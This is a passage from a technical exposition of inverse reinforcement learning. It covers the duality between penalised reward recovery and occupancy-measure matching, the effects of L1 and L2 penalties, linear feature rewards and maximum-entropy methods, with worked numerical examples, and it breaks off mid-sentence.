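J(r) − r·μ_E = −Σ μ_E(s,a) log π_r(a|s).

The right-hand side is the average negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions under the learner's policy. Minimising it alone is maximum likelihood, and adding ψ gives penalised maximum likelihood. For tasks with a fixed number of steps, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* states the same fact in terms of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much less probable the expert's trajectories are under the learner's policy than under the expert's own. When J(r) − r·μ_E is above its minimum,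 the excess equals the weight on entropy times the divergence's excess over its own minimum, so accepting a larger J(r) − r·μ_E in exchange for a smaller penalty makes the expert's actions less likely under the learner's policy.

With a finite sample, the two sides of the identity can differ. The sampled frequencies do not satisfy the flow equations exactly, so the value terms no longer cancel, unless nothing in the environment is random. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that the left-hand side is then easier to minimise. It stays convex in r because J is a maximum of linear functions of r. The negative log-likelihood is V(s) − Q(s,a), a difference of two convex functions, which need not be convex.

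### The duality theorem

Collect the terms of the objective in one function of both the reward and the learner's occupancy measure:

L(μ, r) = ψ(r) + r·(μ − μ_E) + H̄(μ).

The penalised problem is to find the r that minimises the maximum of L over μ. Now reverse the order, and for a fixed μ choose the r that makes L smallest. Only the first two terms involve r, and by the definition of the conjugate the smallest value of ψ(r) − r·(μ_E − μ) is −ψ*(μ_E − μ). What remains is to

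maximise H̄(μ) − ψ*(μ_E − μ) over all occupancy measures μ.

No reward appears in this problem. The learner balances acting as randomly as possible against a penalty, ψ*, on its mismatch with the expert, μ_E − μ. Ho and Ermon proved that the policy trained on the recovered reward solves this problem.

The proof first needs the two orders to give the same value v. A minimax theorem guarantees this if L is concave in μ and convex in r, and if μ ranges over a convex set that is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Next, let r̂ be a reward that solves the penalised problem and μ̂ an occupancy measure that solves the reversed one. Then

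v = min over r of L(μ̂, r) ≤ L(μ̂, r̂) ≤ max over μ of L(μ, r̂) = v.

All the quantities in this chain must be equal, so μ̂ maximises L(μ, r̂). The terms of L(μ, r̂) that depend on μ are r̂·μ + H̄(μ), the objective of a soft-optimal learner with reward r̂. This objective is strictly concave, so it has only one maximiser, and μ̂ is therefore the learner's occupancy measure.

Ho and Ermon concluded from this that someone who wants only the policy can solve the second problem directly, without computing a reward.

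### Where the proof needs its assumptions

The minimax theorem needs only one of the two sets to be compact. The polytope of occupancy measures is compact, so it doesn't matter that the space of rewards is unbounded.

If ψ is not convex, the two problems can have different answers. For example, in a problem with one state and two actions, the expert picks each action half the time, and the only allowed rewards are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Under either reward, the penalised objective is 1.127 and the learner takes the action with reward 1 with probability 0.88. The reversed problem has the value log 2, about 0.693, and its solution is the even split. If every reward on the segment between the two is allowed, the set becomes convex and includes the zero reward, and both problems then have the value 0.693 and the even split as their solution.

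H̄ is strictly concave because mixing two different occupancy measures adds entropy. In each state, the mixture's policy is a weighted average of the two original policies. An average of two different distributions has more entropy than the average of their entropies, so the mixture gains entropy unless the policies agree in every state that both visit. If they do agree there, they follow the same paths from the start and have the same occupancy measure. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that any strictly concave bonus on the policy gives a strictly concave function of μ, so the theorem also holds for bonuses other than entropy. It fails without a bonus, because every policy is optimal under the zero reward.

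The penalty ψ must be convex in the reward function, treated as a list with one number for every state-action pair. Ho and Ermon stress that this differs from being convex in a model's parameters. Suppose a small network computes a reward as the product of three weights, r = w₁w₂w₃, and the researcher penalises w₁² + w₂² + w₃². This penalty is convex in the weights. But the smallest penalty among weights that produce a given r is 3|r|^(2/3), which climbs steeply near zero and then flattens, so it is not convex in r and the theorem doesn't cover it. A squared penalty on the network's output is convex in r however the network computes r, but usually not in the weights, so an optimiser may get stuck before it reaches the solution that the theorem describes. A network of fixed size also restricts which rewards are possible, and the set it can represent is rarely convex, since the average of two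 rewards in the set may need a larger network.

### The recovered reward as a subgradient

The proof also shows which reward is recovered. Since r̂ minimises L(μ̂, r), it maximises (μ_E − μ̂)·r − ψ(r), which is the expert's expected return minus the trained learner's, minus the penalty.

Convex analysis has a name for such a maximiser. A subgradient of a convex function at a point is the slope of a flat surface that touches the graph there and never rises above it. Where the function is smooth, the only subgradient is the gradient, while at a kink there are many. The function |x|, for example, has every slope between −1 and 1 as a subgradient at zero. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour quote the theorem needed here, due to the mathematician R. Tyrrell Rockafellar. For a closed convex ψ, which includes every penalty in this section, r attains the maximum that defines ψ*(x) exactly when r is a subgradient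 of ψ* at x, and exactly when x is a subgradient of ψ at r. With ∂ for the set of subgradients,

r̂ ∈ ∂ψ*(μ_E − μ̂) and μ_E − μ̂ ∈ ∂ψ(r̂).

The second condition implies that the learner can match the expert exactly only if some reward both explains the expert perfectly and has the lowest penalty of all rewards. If the match is exact, zero is a subgradient of ψ at r̂, so r̂ minimises ψ. Conversely, a feasible reward that minimises ψ also minimises the rest of the objective, and the learner trained on it matches the expert.

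The squared penalty ψ(r) = (λ/2)‖r‖² almost never meets this requirement. Its conjugate is ‖x‖²/(2λ), with gradient x/λ, so

r̂ = (μ_E − μ̂)/λ.

The recovered reward is the imitation error divided by λ, so it is positive where the expert spends more time than the learner and negative where the expert spends less. A perfect match would make the reward zero, and a learner with zero reward acts uniformly at random. Some imitation error must therefore remain unless the expert also acts uniformly at random.

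*Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025), a study of language models trained on example answers, argues that learning a reward from demonstrations is at least as stable as learning a policy. For a penalty with curvature at least m, it compares the reward r̂ at the solution with the reward that best separates the expert from some other policy with occupancy measure μ, and concludes that the two rewards differ by at most ‖μ − μ_E‖/m (in suitably paired norms). The proof assumes that the learner at the solution matches the expert exactly, which under a squared penalty makes r̂ zero. Without that assumption, subtracting the first-order conditions for the two rewards still gives a bound, ‖μ − μ̂‖/m, so stability holds relative to the penalised learner rather than the expert.

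The formula for r̂ also settles which member of a shaping family the squared penalty selects. Both μ_E and μ̂ satisfy the flow equations with the same starting distribution, so that distribution cancels from their difference, leaving

Σₐ r̂(s,a) = γ Σ P(s|s',a') r̂(s',a').

The same condition picked out the feasible reward with the smallest L2 norm when the fit was exact. Likewise, the penalised reward is the smallest of all rewards that lead to the same learner. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes a similar observation about *IQ-Learn* (2021), a method that optimises the penalised objective by searching over the function Q instead of the reward. The penalty alone selects among rewards that lead to the same learner, and it selects the smallest, which need not be the true one.

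### How far a squared penalty shrinks the reward

In a problem with a single state, an expert chooses between two actions with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and λ = 0.1. The entries of r̂ sum to zero because both occupancy measures sum to one, so r̂ = (ρ, −ρ) for some ρ. The learner takes the first action with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−2ρ)), and the first-order condition is ρ = (0.8 − p)/0.1. Solving the two equations numerically gives p ≈ 0.746 and ρ ≈ 0.539. The smallest reward that reproduces the expert's probabilities exactly is (0.693, −0.693), so the penalty shrinks the reward by about 22%.

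Both problems in the duality theorem have the value 0.538 here. In the first, the penalised objective is the penalty on the reward (0.029) plus the soft-optimal value (0.832) minus the expert's expected reward (0.323). In the second, the objective is the learner's entropy (0.567) minus the penalty on its mismatch with the expert (0.029).

| λ | Learner's probability of action 1 | Recovered reward |
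|---|---|---|
| 0 (smallest exact fit) | 0.800 | ±0.693 |
| 0.01 | 0.793 | ±0.672 |
| 0.1 | 0.746 | ±0.539 |
| 1 | 0.599 | ±0.201 |
| 10 | 0.514 | ±0.029 |

The penalty shrinks the reward in general, as it does in this example. Let r† be the feasible reward with the smallest penalty. No reward fits better than r†, so if r̂ had a larger penalty, r† would do better on the whole objective. Hence ‖r̂‖ ≤ ‖r†‖, and since the mismatch equals λr̂, its norm is at most λ‖r†‖. In the example, this bound is 0.098 and the actual mismatch is 0.076. As λ goes to zero, r̂ approaches r†, so choosing the exact fit with the smallest penalty is the limiting case of trading fit against penalty.

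The learner is also at least as random as the expert whenever ψ is non-negative and zero at the zero reward. Setting μ = μ_E in the second problem makes the mismatch penalty zero. The solution μ̂ must do at least as well, so H̄(μ̂) ≥ H̄(μ_E) + ψ*(μ_E − μ̂). In the example, the expert's entropy is 0.500 and the learner's is 0.567. The shrunken reward understates how much the expert cared about the difference between the actions. Ng and Russell's margin term has the opposite bias.

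A researcher with a prior guess r₀ can penalise (λ/2)‖r − r₀‖² instead. The recovered reward is then r₀ + (μ_E − μ̂)/λ, so it differs from the guess only in proportion to the remaining mismatch between μ_E and μ̂. If r₀ already explains the expert's behaviour, the fit is exact and the penalty does not shrink the reward.

### Penalties that leave small errors free

The squared penalty on the reward penalises every mismatch. The L1 penalty, λ times the sum of the absolute rewards, does so only above a threshold. Its conjugate is the maximum over r of a sum of terms x(s,a)r(s,a) − λ|r(s,a)|. If |x(s,a)| ≤ λ, the best choice is r(s,a) = 0 and the term is zero. Otherwise the term can be made arbitrarily large. Mismatches of up to λ on each pair are therefore allowed without penalty, larger ones are forbidden, and the learner's policy has the highest entropy of any within this tolerance.

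| Penalty on the reward r | Price of a mismatch x |
|---|---|
| None | Zero if x = 0, infinite otherwise |
| (λ/2)‖r‖² | ‖x‖²/(2λ) |
| λ‖r‖ (L2 norm, not squared) | Zero if ‖x‖ ≤ λ, infinite otherwise |
| λ times the sum of absolute rewards | Zero if no entry of x exceeds λ in size, infinite otherwise |
| Zero if no reward exceeds B in size, infinite otherwise | B times the sum of the absolute entries of x |

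Dudík, Phillips and Schapire (2007), in *Maximum Entropy Density Estimation with Generalized Regularization*, worked out these pairs for the simpler problem of mapping where a bird species lives from a short list of sightings. Their method considers distributions under which the average of each feature, such as temperature, is close to its average over the sightings, and picks the one closest to a default distribution. If the features are indicators of the individual outcomes and the default is uniform, this is inverse reinforcement learning with a single state. A penalty on the feature weights becomes a tolerance on the averages in the same way.

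For the expert with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, an L1 penalty with λ = 0.05 makes (0.65, 0.20, 0.15) the most random policy within the tolerance, and the recovered reward is (1.179, 0, −0.288). The exact fit with the smallest L1 norm was (1.253, 0, −0.693). The second action's reward is zero because the subgradient condition allows a nonzero reward only where the learner's probability differs from the expert's by the full λ, and on the second action the two probabilities are equal. Increasing λ to 0.1 gives the policy (0.6, 0.2, 0.2), and the second and third actions then have the same reward. Once λ reaches about 0.367, the uniform policy is within the tolerance and the whole reward is zero.

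*The Maximum Entropy Relaxation Path* (Dubiner, Gavish and Singer, 2013) computes the solution of this one-state problem for every value of the tolerance and any default distribution. The path has a simple piecewise linear description, and in various realistic settings computing it takes a number of operations proportional to n log n for n outcomes. A researcher with held-out data then has to compare only a small set of solutions, instead of one for every possible λ.

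The tolerance can also be set from the sampling error. Dudík and colleagues point out that sample averages almost never equal the true ones, so requiring equality would almost always exclude the true distribution. For m independent observations and n features between 0 and 1, all the sample averages lie within √(log(2n/δ)/(2m)) of the true ones with probability at least 1 − δ. For three actions (n = 3), 1,000 observations and δ = 0.05, this is 0.049, almost the tolerance used in the first calculation above. The steps of a trajectory are not independent, so for demonstrations of a longer task, m would have to be the number of trajectories.

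Dudík and colleagues also read the penalty as the negative logarithm of a prior distribution over the weights. The squared penalty corresponds to a Gaussian prior, and the L1 penalty to a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero. Minimising the penalised objective then finds the most probable weights given the data. Altun and Smola (2006), in *Unifying Divergence Minimization and Statistical Inference via Convex Duality*, prove a general version of this link between approximate matching and priors. Shrinkage seems less of a distortion on this reading, provided the researcher expects rewards near zero. However, the penalty weight λ should fall like 1/m if it represents a fixed prior, which counts once against m observations, but only like 1/√m if it tracks sampling error.

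### Hard restrictions do not shrink a reward that fits

An indicator penalty is zero inside the allowed set, so every allowed reward has the lowest possible penalty. The condition for an exact match then implies that the learner reproduces the expert whenever the set contains a feasible reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this for convex sets of rewards, and add that the solutions are exactly the feasible rewards inside the set.

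Suppose the two-action expert's rewards must lie between −1 and 1. The rewards (0.693, −0.693) satisfy this constraint, so the learner takes the first action with probability 0.8 and the gap between the two rewards remains 1.386. Adding any constant between −0.307 and 0.307 to both entries gives another solution. According to the table, the penalty for mismatch is the sum of the absolute entries of x, which has a kink at x = 0. This sum has many subgradients there, so a non-zero reward can coexist with a perfect match.

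If the bound is 0.5, the set contains no feasible reward. The solution is (0.5, −0.5), so the reward does shrink, and the learner takes the first action with probability 0.731. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour note that in such cases the method returns the reward under which the expert is least suboptimal. Ho and Ermon observe that widening the allowed set by some factor multiplies the penalty on mismatch by the same factor, which has the same effect as putting less weight on entropy.

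Anchor actions likewise fix the level of the reward without shrinking it. When the reward is restricted to weighted sums of features, the penalty for imitation error depends only on differences in feature expectations.

### When no finite reward is optimal

Without a penalty on the reward, any mismatch between the learner's occupancy measure μ and the expert's μ_E makes the learner's loss infinite, and Ho and Ermon conclude that the two must be equal. Each entry of the reward then acts as a Lagrange multiplier for the constraint μ(s,a) = μ_E(s,a). They use this to reinterpret older algorithms that retrain the learner after every change to the reward. The gradient of J(r) − r·μ_E is μ − μ_E, so these algorithms raise the reward wherever the expert spends more time than the current learner, and repeat until the two occupancy measures match.

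The conclusion assumes that some reward attains the optimum, but sometimes none does. Suppose the expert with two actions always takes the first. With r = (ρ, −ρ), the objective is log(1 + e^(−2ρ)), which is 0.127 at ρ = 1, 0.018 at ρ = 2 and 0.00005 at ρ = 5. It approaches zero as ρ grows but never reaches it. The learner also approaches the expert, but with any finite reward a soft-optimal learner sometimes takes the second action. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour trace the problem to the slope of the entropy, which becomes infinite as the probability of any action goes to zero, so that only an infinite reward could balance it. For density estimation, Dudík and colleagues prove that the distributions still converge to the correct one when the weights diverge.

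Real demonstrations nearly always cause this problem. Ho and Ermon point out that in a large environment most state-action pairs never appear in the data, and an exact match would require the learner to avoid all of them. Without a penalty, an algorithm would keep lowering the rewards of unseen actions for as long as it ran.

A penalty that grows without limit as the reward becomes large in any direction prevents this. Putting μ = μ_E into the definition of J shows that J(r) − r·μ_E is at least H̄(μ_E), which is never negative. So the rest of the objective cannot offset the growing penalty, and the minimum lies at a finite reward. Every norm grows this way, and so does the indicator of a closed and bounded set. For the expert who always takes the first action, the squared penalty with λ = 0.1 gives a reward of ±1.064 and a learner that takes the first action 89% of the time.

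The penalty has to cover every state-action pair, including those the expert avoids. *LS-IQ* (2023) reports that a squared penalty averaged over only the expert's state-action pairs causes instabilities when actions are continuous. With finitely many actions, such a penalty stays the same however negative the reward is on an action the expert never takes, so there is again no finite solution.

When a solution exists, strict concavity of the entropy guarantees that the learner's policy is unique for any convex penalty, but more than one optimal reward may produce that policy. For example, with the two-action expert whose probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 and an L1 penalty with λ = 0.1, the learner's policy is (0.7, 0.3), and every reward with r₁ ≥ 0 ≥ r₂ and a gap of 0.847 is optimal. As with exact fits, a strictly convex penalty allows at most one optimal reward. A strongly convex penalty, whose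 curvature stays above some positive number, also grows in every direction. *IQ-Learn* relies on strong convexity for a unique pair of policy and reward.

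## Restricting rewards to weighted sums of fixed features

Learning a separate reward for every state-action pair is rarely practical. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a driver who trades off following distance, speed, a slight preference for the middle lane and other things. These considerations are easy to list but hard to weight, so they fix the list and treat only the weights as unknown. In one test problem, they divide a 128 × 128 grid into 64 square regions and define one feature per region, equal to 1 inside it and 0 elsewhere. This leaves 64 weights to learn instead of a separate reward for each of the 16,384 cells.

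A linear reward class contains every reward r = w·φ whose weights w lie in an allowed set W. Restricting the reward to this class amounts to using an indicator penalty, which is convex whenever W is convex because averaging two weight vectors averages the corresponding rewards. The duality theorem therefore applies, and the conjugate ψ* gives the learner's loss.

### From weights to a loss

Write φ̄_E for the expert's feature expectations, φ̄ for the learner's, and g = φ̄_E − φ̄ for the gap between them. Under the reward w·φ, the expert's expected reward exceeds the learner's by w·g, so

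ψ*(μ_E − μ) = sup over w in W of w·g.

The loss depends on the two occupancy measures only through one number per feature. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, interpret this supremum as a worst case. They take the true reward to be somewhere in the class, so the supremum is the most by which the learner can fall short of the expert.

If W contains all weight vectors, any non-zero gap in a feature's expectation makes the loss infinite, since the weight on that feature can grow without limit in the direction of the gap. The learner must then match every feature expectation exactly.

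Suppose instead that the weights lie in the L2 ball ‖w‖ ≤ 1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·g is at most ‖w‖‖g‖, with equality when w points in the same direction as g. The loss is therefore ‖g‖, the Euclidean distance between the two vectors of feature expectations. The worst-case weights are g/‖g‖, the gap scaled to length one. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) also derive these weights in *Online Apprenticeship Learning*.

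Abbeel and Ng's guarantee follows directly. If the learner brings ‖g‖ below ε, its expected reward is within ε of the expert's for every weight vector in the ball, including the true one. The learner doesn't need to identify the true weights, and Abbeel and Ng point out that their algorithm may not recover them. They assume the true weights lie in a smaller set than the ball. Their features are between 0 and 1, and the absolute weights sum to at most 1, which keeps every reward between −1 and 1. If W were this smaller set, the loss would be the largest absolute entry of g, which is never more than ‖g‖. Using the ball therefore requires a closer match than their assumption does.

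### When the signs of the weights are known

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, object that a learner that matches the expert does only about as well as the expert, whether the expert is good or bad. They restrict the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. A linear function on this set takes its largest value at a corner, where all the weight is on one feature, so the loss is the largest signed entry of g, which is the learner's worst shortfall on any feature.

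Suppose an expert driver's averages are 0.60 for speed and 0.90 for safe distance. The table compares three learners.

| Learner's averages | Gap g | Euclidean distance | Largest absolute gap | Worst shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.60, 0.90) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.70, 0.85) | (−0.10, 0.05) | 0.112 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| (0.70, 0.95) | (−0.10, −0.05) | 0.112 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

The worst shortfall can be negative, so it is not a distance. The last learner is faster than the expert and keeps a safer distance, so it earns at least 0.05 more than the expert for any non-negative weights. A learner can always bring the worst shortfall down to zero by copying the expert, so the best learner does at least as well as the expert under every reward in the class.

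The three-action expert chooses with probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose a single feature marks action 1, and the learner takes that action with probability p. Under the L2 ball, the loss is |0.7 − p|, so the best learner has p = 0.7. Under Syed and Schapire's restriction, the only possible weight is 1, so the loss is 0.7 − p and the best learner always takes action 1.

Neither of the two original methods includes an entropy bonus. Ho and Ermon recover them from the entropy-regularised problem by multiplying every weight in W by a constant α and letting α grow. At α = 1, both restrictions give a weight of 1 in this example, and the learner takes action 1 with probability 0.576. This probability rises to 0.7 at α = 1.54 under both restrictions. For larger α, it stays at 0.7 under the ball but keeps rising under non-negative weights, reaching 0.909 at α = 3.

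The learner can beat the expert because of prior knowledge about which features are good. If an expert drives slowly because the true reward penalises speed, a learner that treats speed as good will drive faster and earn less reward. Syed and Schapire therefore recommend including both a feature and its negative when its sign is uncertain. If the negatives of all the features are included, plus one feature that is always zero, the allowed rewards are exactly those whose weights on the original features have absolute values summing to at most 1. The loss becomes the largest absolute gap, and the learner goes back to mimicking the expert. Including even one feature with both signs keeps the loss from falling below zero, which removes any guaranteed improvement. The learner can still exceed the expert on the other features without increasing the loss.

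They compared the method with Abbeel and Ng's in a simulated car on a three-lane highway. The features rewarded speed, avoiding contact with other cars, and staying off the grass. One expert always drove at top speed and ignored collisions, while another drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road.

| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
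| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Matching the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Known signs, fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Matching the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Known signs, bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

The bad expert left room for improvement on all three features, and the learner improved on all of them. The learner also had fewer collisions than the fast expert, but that result is harder to attribute to the loss. The fast expert already had the highest possible average speed, so the worst shortfall could not fall below zero, and copying the expert, collisions included, would also have achieved zero.

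If the signs of the reward weights are known, a learner can do without an expert. Setting φ̄_E to zero turns the problem into maximising the lowest feature expectation. In the simulator, this produced a car that drove at medium speed without collisions or leaving the road. Because no demonstrations were used, that behaviour came entirely from the choice of features and their scales.

### Maximum entropy with free weights

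Matching feature expectations exactly usually leaves many policies to choose from. With the single feature for action 1, every policy of the form (0.7, q, 0.3 − q) matches the three-action expert. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed choosing the distribution with the greatest entropy, on the grounds that any other would express a preference that the features do not imply. In terms of occupancy measures, the problem is to

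maximise H̄(μ) subject to φ̄ = φ̄_E.

This is the learner's side of the duality theorem when the weights are unrestricted. To solve it, attach a multiplier wᵢ to the constraint on each feature and maximise

H̄(μ) + w·(φ̄ − φ̄_E)

over μ. The term w·φ̄ is the learner's expected reward under w·φ, so the maximiser is the occupancy measure of the soft-optimal policy for that reward. The multipliers are the reward weights. It remains to choose them by minimising

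J(w·φ) − w·φ̄_E over all w,

where J is the soft-optimal value. The gradient of this objective is φ̄ − φ̄_E, so gradient descent raises the weight of any feature that the expert collects more of than the current learner does, and it stops when the two agree. If φ̄_E comes from the expert's true occupancy measure, the same weights also maximise the likelihood of the expert's actions.

*A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) uses the policy as the variable in its derivation. The constrained problem is then not convex in general, although the same recipe still leads to the soft-optimal policy. With occupancy measures as the variable, the problem is convex because the constraints are linear and H̄ is concave. The objective in w is also convex, because J is convex in the reward and the reward is linear in w. *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement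 Learning* (2026) notes that this argument depends on linearity. It then replaces the weighted sum with rewards based on a distance between a state's features and the learned parameters, so the argument no longer holds.

In the three-action problem, the rewards are (w, 0, 0) and the learner takes action 1 with probability e^w/(e^w + 2). Setting this to 0.7 gives w = 1.54 and the policy (0.7, 0.15, 0.15). The learner loses the expert's preference for action 2 over action 3 because no feature distinguishes them. If the true reward depends only on the feature, the learner still earns exactly what the expert earns.

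Ziebart and colleagues originally stated their model for whole paths. Take an environment with no randomness, a fixed number of steps and no discounting. Multiplying the soft-optimal action probabilities along a path makes the intermediate value terms cancel, which leaves

P(path) = exp(total reward of the path − V(s₀)).

In the path model, paths from the same start with equal reward are equally likely, and one more unit of reward makes a path e times as likely. Other models of a noisy expert lack this property. Suppose a driver at A can take a direct road to B or a road that later forks into two routes to B, and all three routes have the same reward. The path model gives each route probability ⅓. If the driver weighs each turn by the best reward obtainable after it, the two turns get equal weight, so the direct road gets ½ and the other routes get ¼ each. In the soft-optimal model, the fork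 adds log 2 to the value of the second road, so the driver takes that road with probability ⅔ and each route again gets ⅓.

For random environments, Ziebart and colleagues used an approximation in which the probability of an action is proportional to the exponential of the total reward, averaged over the possible outcomes. Suppose the agent can choose between a safe action with reward 0 and a gamble with reward 2 or −2, each equally likely. The average exponential is 1 for the safe action and about 3.76 for the gamble, so this model's agent gambles 79% of the time. A soft-optimal agent would choose each action half the time, because both have the same expected reward.

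Gleave and Toyer explain a related problem with maximising the entropy of whole paths. That entropy includes the randomness of the environment's transitions, so maximising it favours actions with uncertain outcomes. They recommend causal entropy, measured by H̄, which counts only the randomness of the agent's choices given the current state. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies causal entropy to large populations in which each agent responds to the distribution of all the others. With linear rewards, the paper again obtains a problem that is convex in the weights.

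The first large test of maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning used taxi routes in Pittsburgh. Ziebart and colleagues recorded 25 drivers for 12 weeks as they drove more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. They described each path by 22 counts, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. After fitting the weights on a fifth of the usable trips, they predicted the route of each remaining trip from its start and destination.

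| Method | Average share of route predicted | Trips with at least 90% of the route predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route by expected travel time | 72.38% | 43.12% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.29% | 46.56% |
| Action-by-action model | 77.30% | 50.37% |
| Lowest-cost route from the action-by-action weights | 77.74% | 50.75% |
| Maximum entropy over paths | 78.79% | 52.98% |

The improvement over the best alternative is statistically significant but only about one percentage point on the first measure. Even the weakest learned method achieves 2.9 points of the 6.4-point gain over the fastest route, so nearly half of that gain comes from learning weights at all. The test measures how well the methods predict routes, but it cannot establish that the learned weights are the drivers' own, because those are unknown.

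### Penalties on the weights

The expert's measured feature averages contain sampling error. As with unrestricted rewards, the remedy is a convex penalty, here a penalty Ω(w) on the weights. The corresponding reward penalty ψ(r) is the smallest Ω(w) among the weights that produce r, and it is convex because r is linear in w. The learner's loss is then Ω*(g), the conjugate of Ω evaluated at the feature gap g.

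With the squared L2 penalty (λ/2)‖w‖², the loss is ‖g‖²/(2λ), and at the solution

φ̄_E − φ̄ = λw.

The learner's expected value for a feature is below the expert's when the feature's weight is positive and above it when the weight is negative. The gap is proportional to the size of the weight, so the features with the largest weights in the fitted reward have the largest errors.

The L1 penalty λ Σ|wᵢ| works as it does on individual rewards, except that the tolerance of λ now applies to the gap between the learner's and the expert's average for each feature. A feature drops out of the reward if the learner comes within λ of the expert's average without any incentive to do so. Dudík and colleagues explain that the slope of the absolute value jumps at zero, so a weight of zero usually stays exactly zero after a small change in λ or in the measured averages. Under the squared penalty, a weight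 is zero only if the learner already matches the expert's average perfectly.

For the three-action expert with one feature marking action 1, the two penalties give the following results.

| λ | L1: weight | L1: probability of action 1 | Squared L2: weight | Squared L2: probability of action 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.54 | 0.70 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 1.31 | 0.65 | 1.26 | 0.64 |
| 0.2 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
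| 0.367 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

At λ = 0.05, the L1 penalty allows the learner to take action 1 with probability 0.65 instead of 0.7, and the weight falls from 1.54 to 1.31. When λ reaches about 0.367, the tolerance equals the full difference between 0.7 and ⅓, so the learner acts uniformly at random and the L1 penalty removes the feature, which the squared penalty never does.

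L1 has an advantage over L2 when a researcher lists many features and only a few matter. For density estimation, the one-state version of the problem, Dudík and colleagues bound how much worse the fitted distribution predicts new data than the best distribution of the same form. Their bound for the L1 penalty grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of features as irrelevant ones are added, while their bound for the L2 norm grows with the square root of that number. They caution that L2 may do better in practice than its bound suggests. Ziebart and colleagues cite the same link between L1 penalties and uncertain feature averages, and their taxi experiment used an optimisation method with an L1-like effect on the weights.

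Adding the two penalties gives λ Σ|wᵢ| + (β/2)‖w‖², which statisticians call the elastic net. A gap of up to λ on a feature then incurs no penalty, and a larger gap is allowed but incurs a penalty of (|gᵢ| − λ)²/(2β). *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations* (2025) instead applies the elastic net to the change in the weights at each iteration, so that only the weights of the most important features change at once. This limits the steps but doesn't directly penalise the final weights, which can still become large over many iterations.

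### The scale of a feature

Multiplying a feature by 10 and dividing its weight by 10 gives the same reward, so with free weights the features' units make no difference to the learner. A norm penalty makes the units matter because it applies to the weight, not to the feature's contribution to the reward. If a researcher multiplies a feature by c, the penalty for the same contribution is c times smaller under L1 and c² times smaller under squared L2. Adding a constant to a feature does not change the gap, since both occupancy measures sum to one.

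In the three-action problem with an L1 penalty of 0.05, if the feature equals 10 on action 1 instead of 1, the tolerance on that action's probability shrinks to 0.005. The learner then takes action 1 with probability 0.695, and the action's reward is 1.52 instead of 1.31. If the feature equals 0.1, even a uniformly random learner is within the tolerance, so the feature is dropped. The expert, the data and λ are the same in all three cases.

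The hard restrictions depend on scale in the same way. Neu and Szepesvári (2012) argue in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods* that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee assumes the researcher knows the correct scales. Suppose the expert's feature expectations are (0, 0.5) and the learner's are (−0.01, 0.5), a Euclidean distance of only 0.01. If both features have a true weight of 1, the learner earns 98% of what the expert earns. But if the first feature's true weight is 1,000, the expert earns 0.5 and the learner earns −9.5. This does not contradict the guarantee, because the true weights lie far outside the unit ball. A bound on the weights is therefore a substantive claim about how much each feature could matter, in the units the researcher chose.

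Neu and Szepesvári also tested the effect in 10 × 10 gridworlds with five features, which they multiplied by a random invertible matrix, so the true reward was still a weighted sum of the new features. The mean error of Abbeel and Ng's max-margin method rose from 0.047 to 0.070. The error stayed close to zero for a method that measures its steps by the change in the policy, and therefore does not depend on how one writes the weights. The max-margin errors on the original features had a standard deviation of 0.148, larger than the increase, which weakens the evidence. The error measure also favours Neu and Szepesvári's method, which directly minimises the squared difference between the learner's policy and the expert's, whereas Abbeel and Ng guarantee only a similar reward.

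Rotating the features doesn't change the L2 norm of the weights, so an L2 penalty still gives the same reward. The L1 norm does change, and a reward that uses only two of the original features may use all of the rotated ones, so a solution's sparsity depends on which features the researcher chose.

A common remedy is to divide each feature by its standard deviation in the sample. Dudík and colleagues show that, under an L1 penalty, this gives each feature a tolerance proportional to its standard deviation, just as the sampling error of an average is. They justify the practice with a bound that suggests slightly wider tolerances. The scaling makes the result independent of the original units, but it sets the tolerance by how precisely the data measure a feature and ignores how much the feature matters. Suppose a collision occurs in one of every 1,000 independent observations and the sample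 contains 1,000 observations. The standard error of the collision rate is then about 0.001, as large as the rate itself, so with a tolerance of one standard error the learner could have twice as many collisions as the expert without any penalty.

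## Algorithms for linear rewards, and what their weights mean

To match the expert, a learner has to reach the point φ̄_E in the set of feature expectations that policies can produce. This set is convex, and its corners come from deterministic policies, which take one fixed action in each state. A task with n states and m actions has mⁿ such policies, so nobody can write the set down for a task of realistic size. The early algorithms avoid listing the policies by solving ordinary reinforcement learning problems. They choose weights w, compute an optimal policy for the reward w·φ, use that policy's feature expectations to choose new weights, and repeat.

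### The maximum-margin and projection methods

The maximum-margin method of Abbeel and Ng starts from an arbitrary policy and keeps a list of all the policies it finds. In each round it looks for the weights under which the expert beats every policy on the list by the largest margin t:

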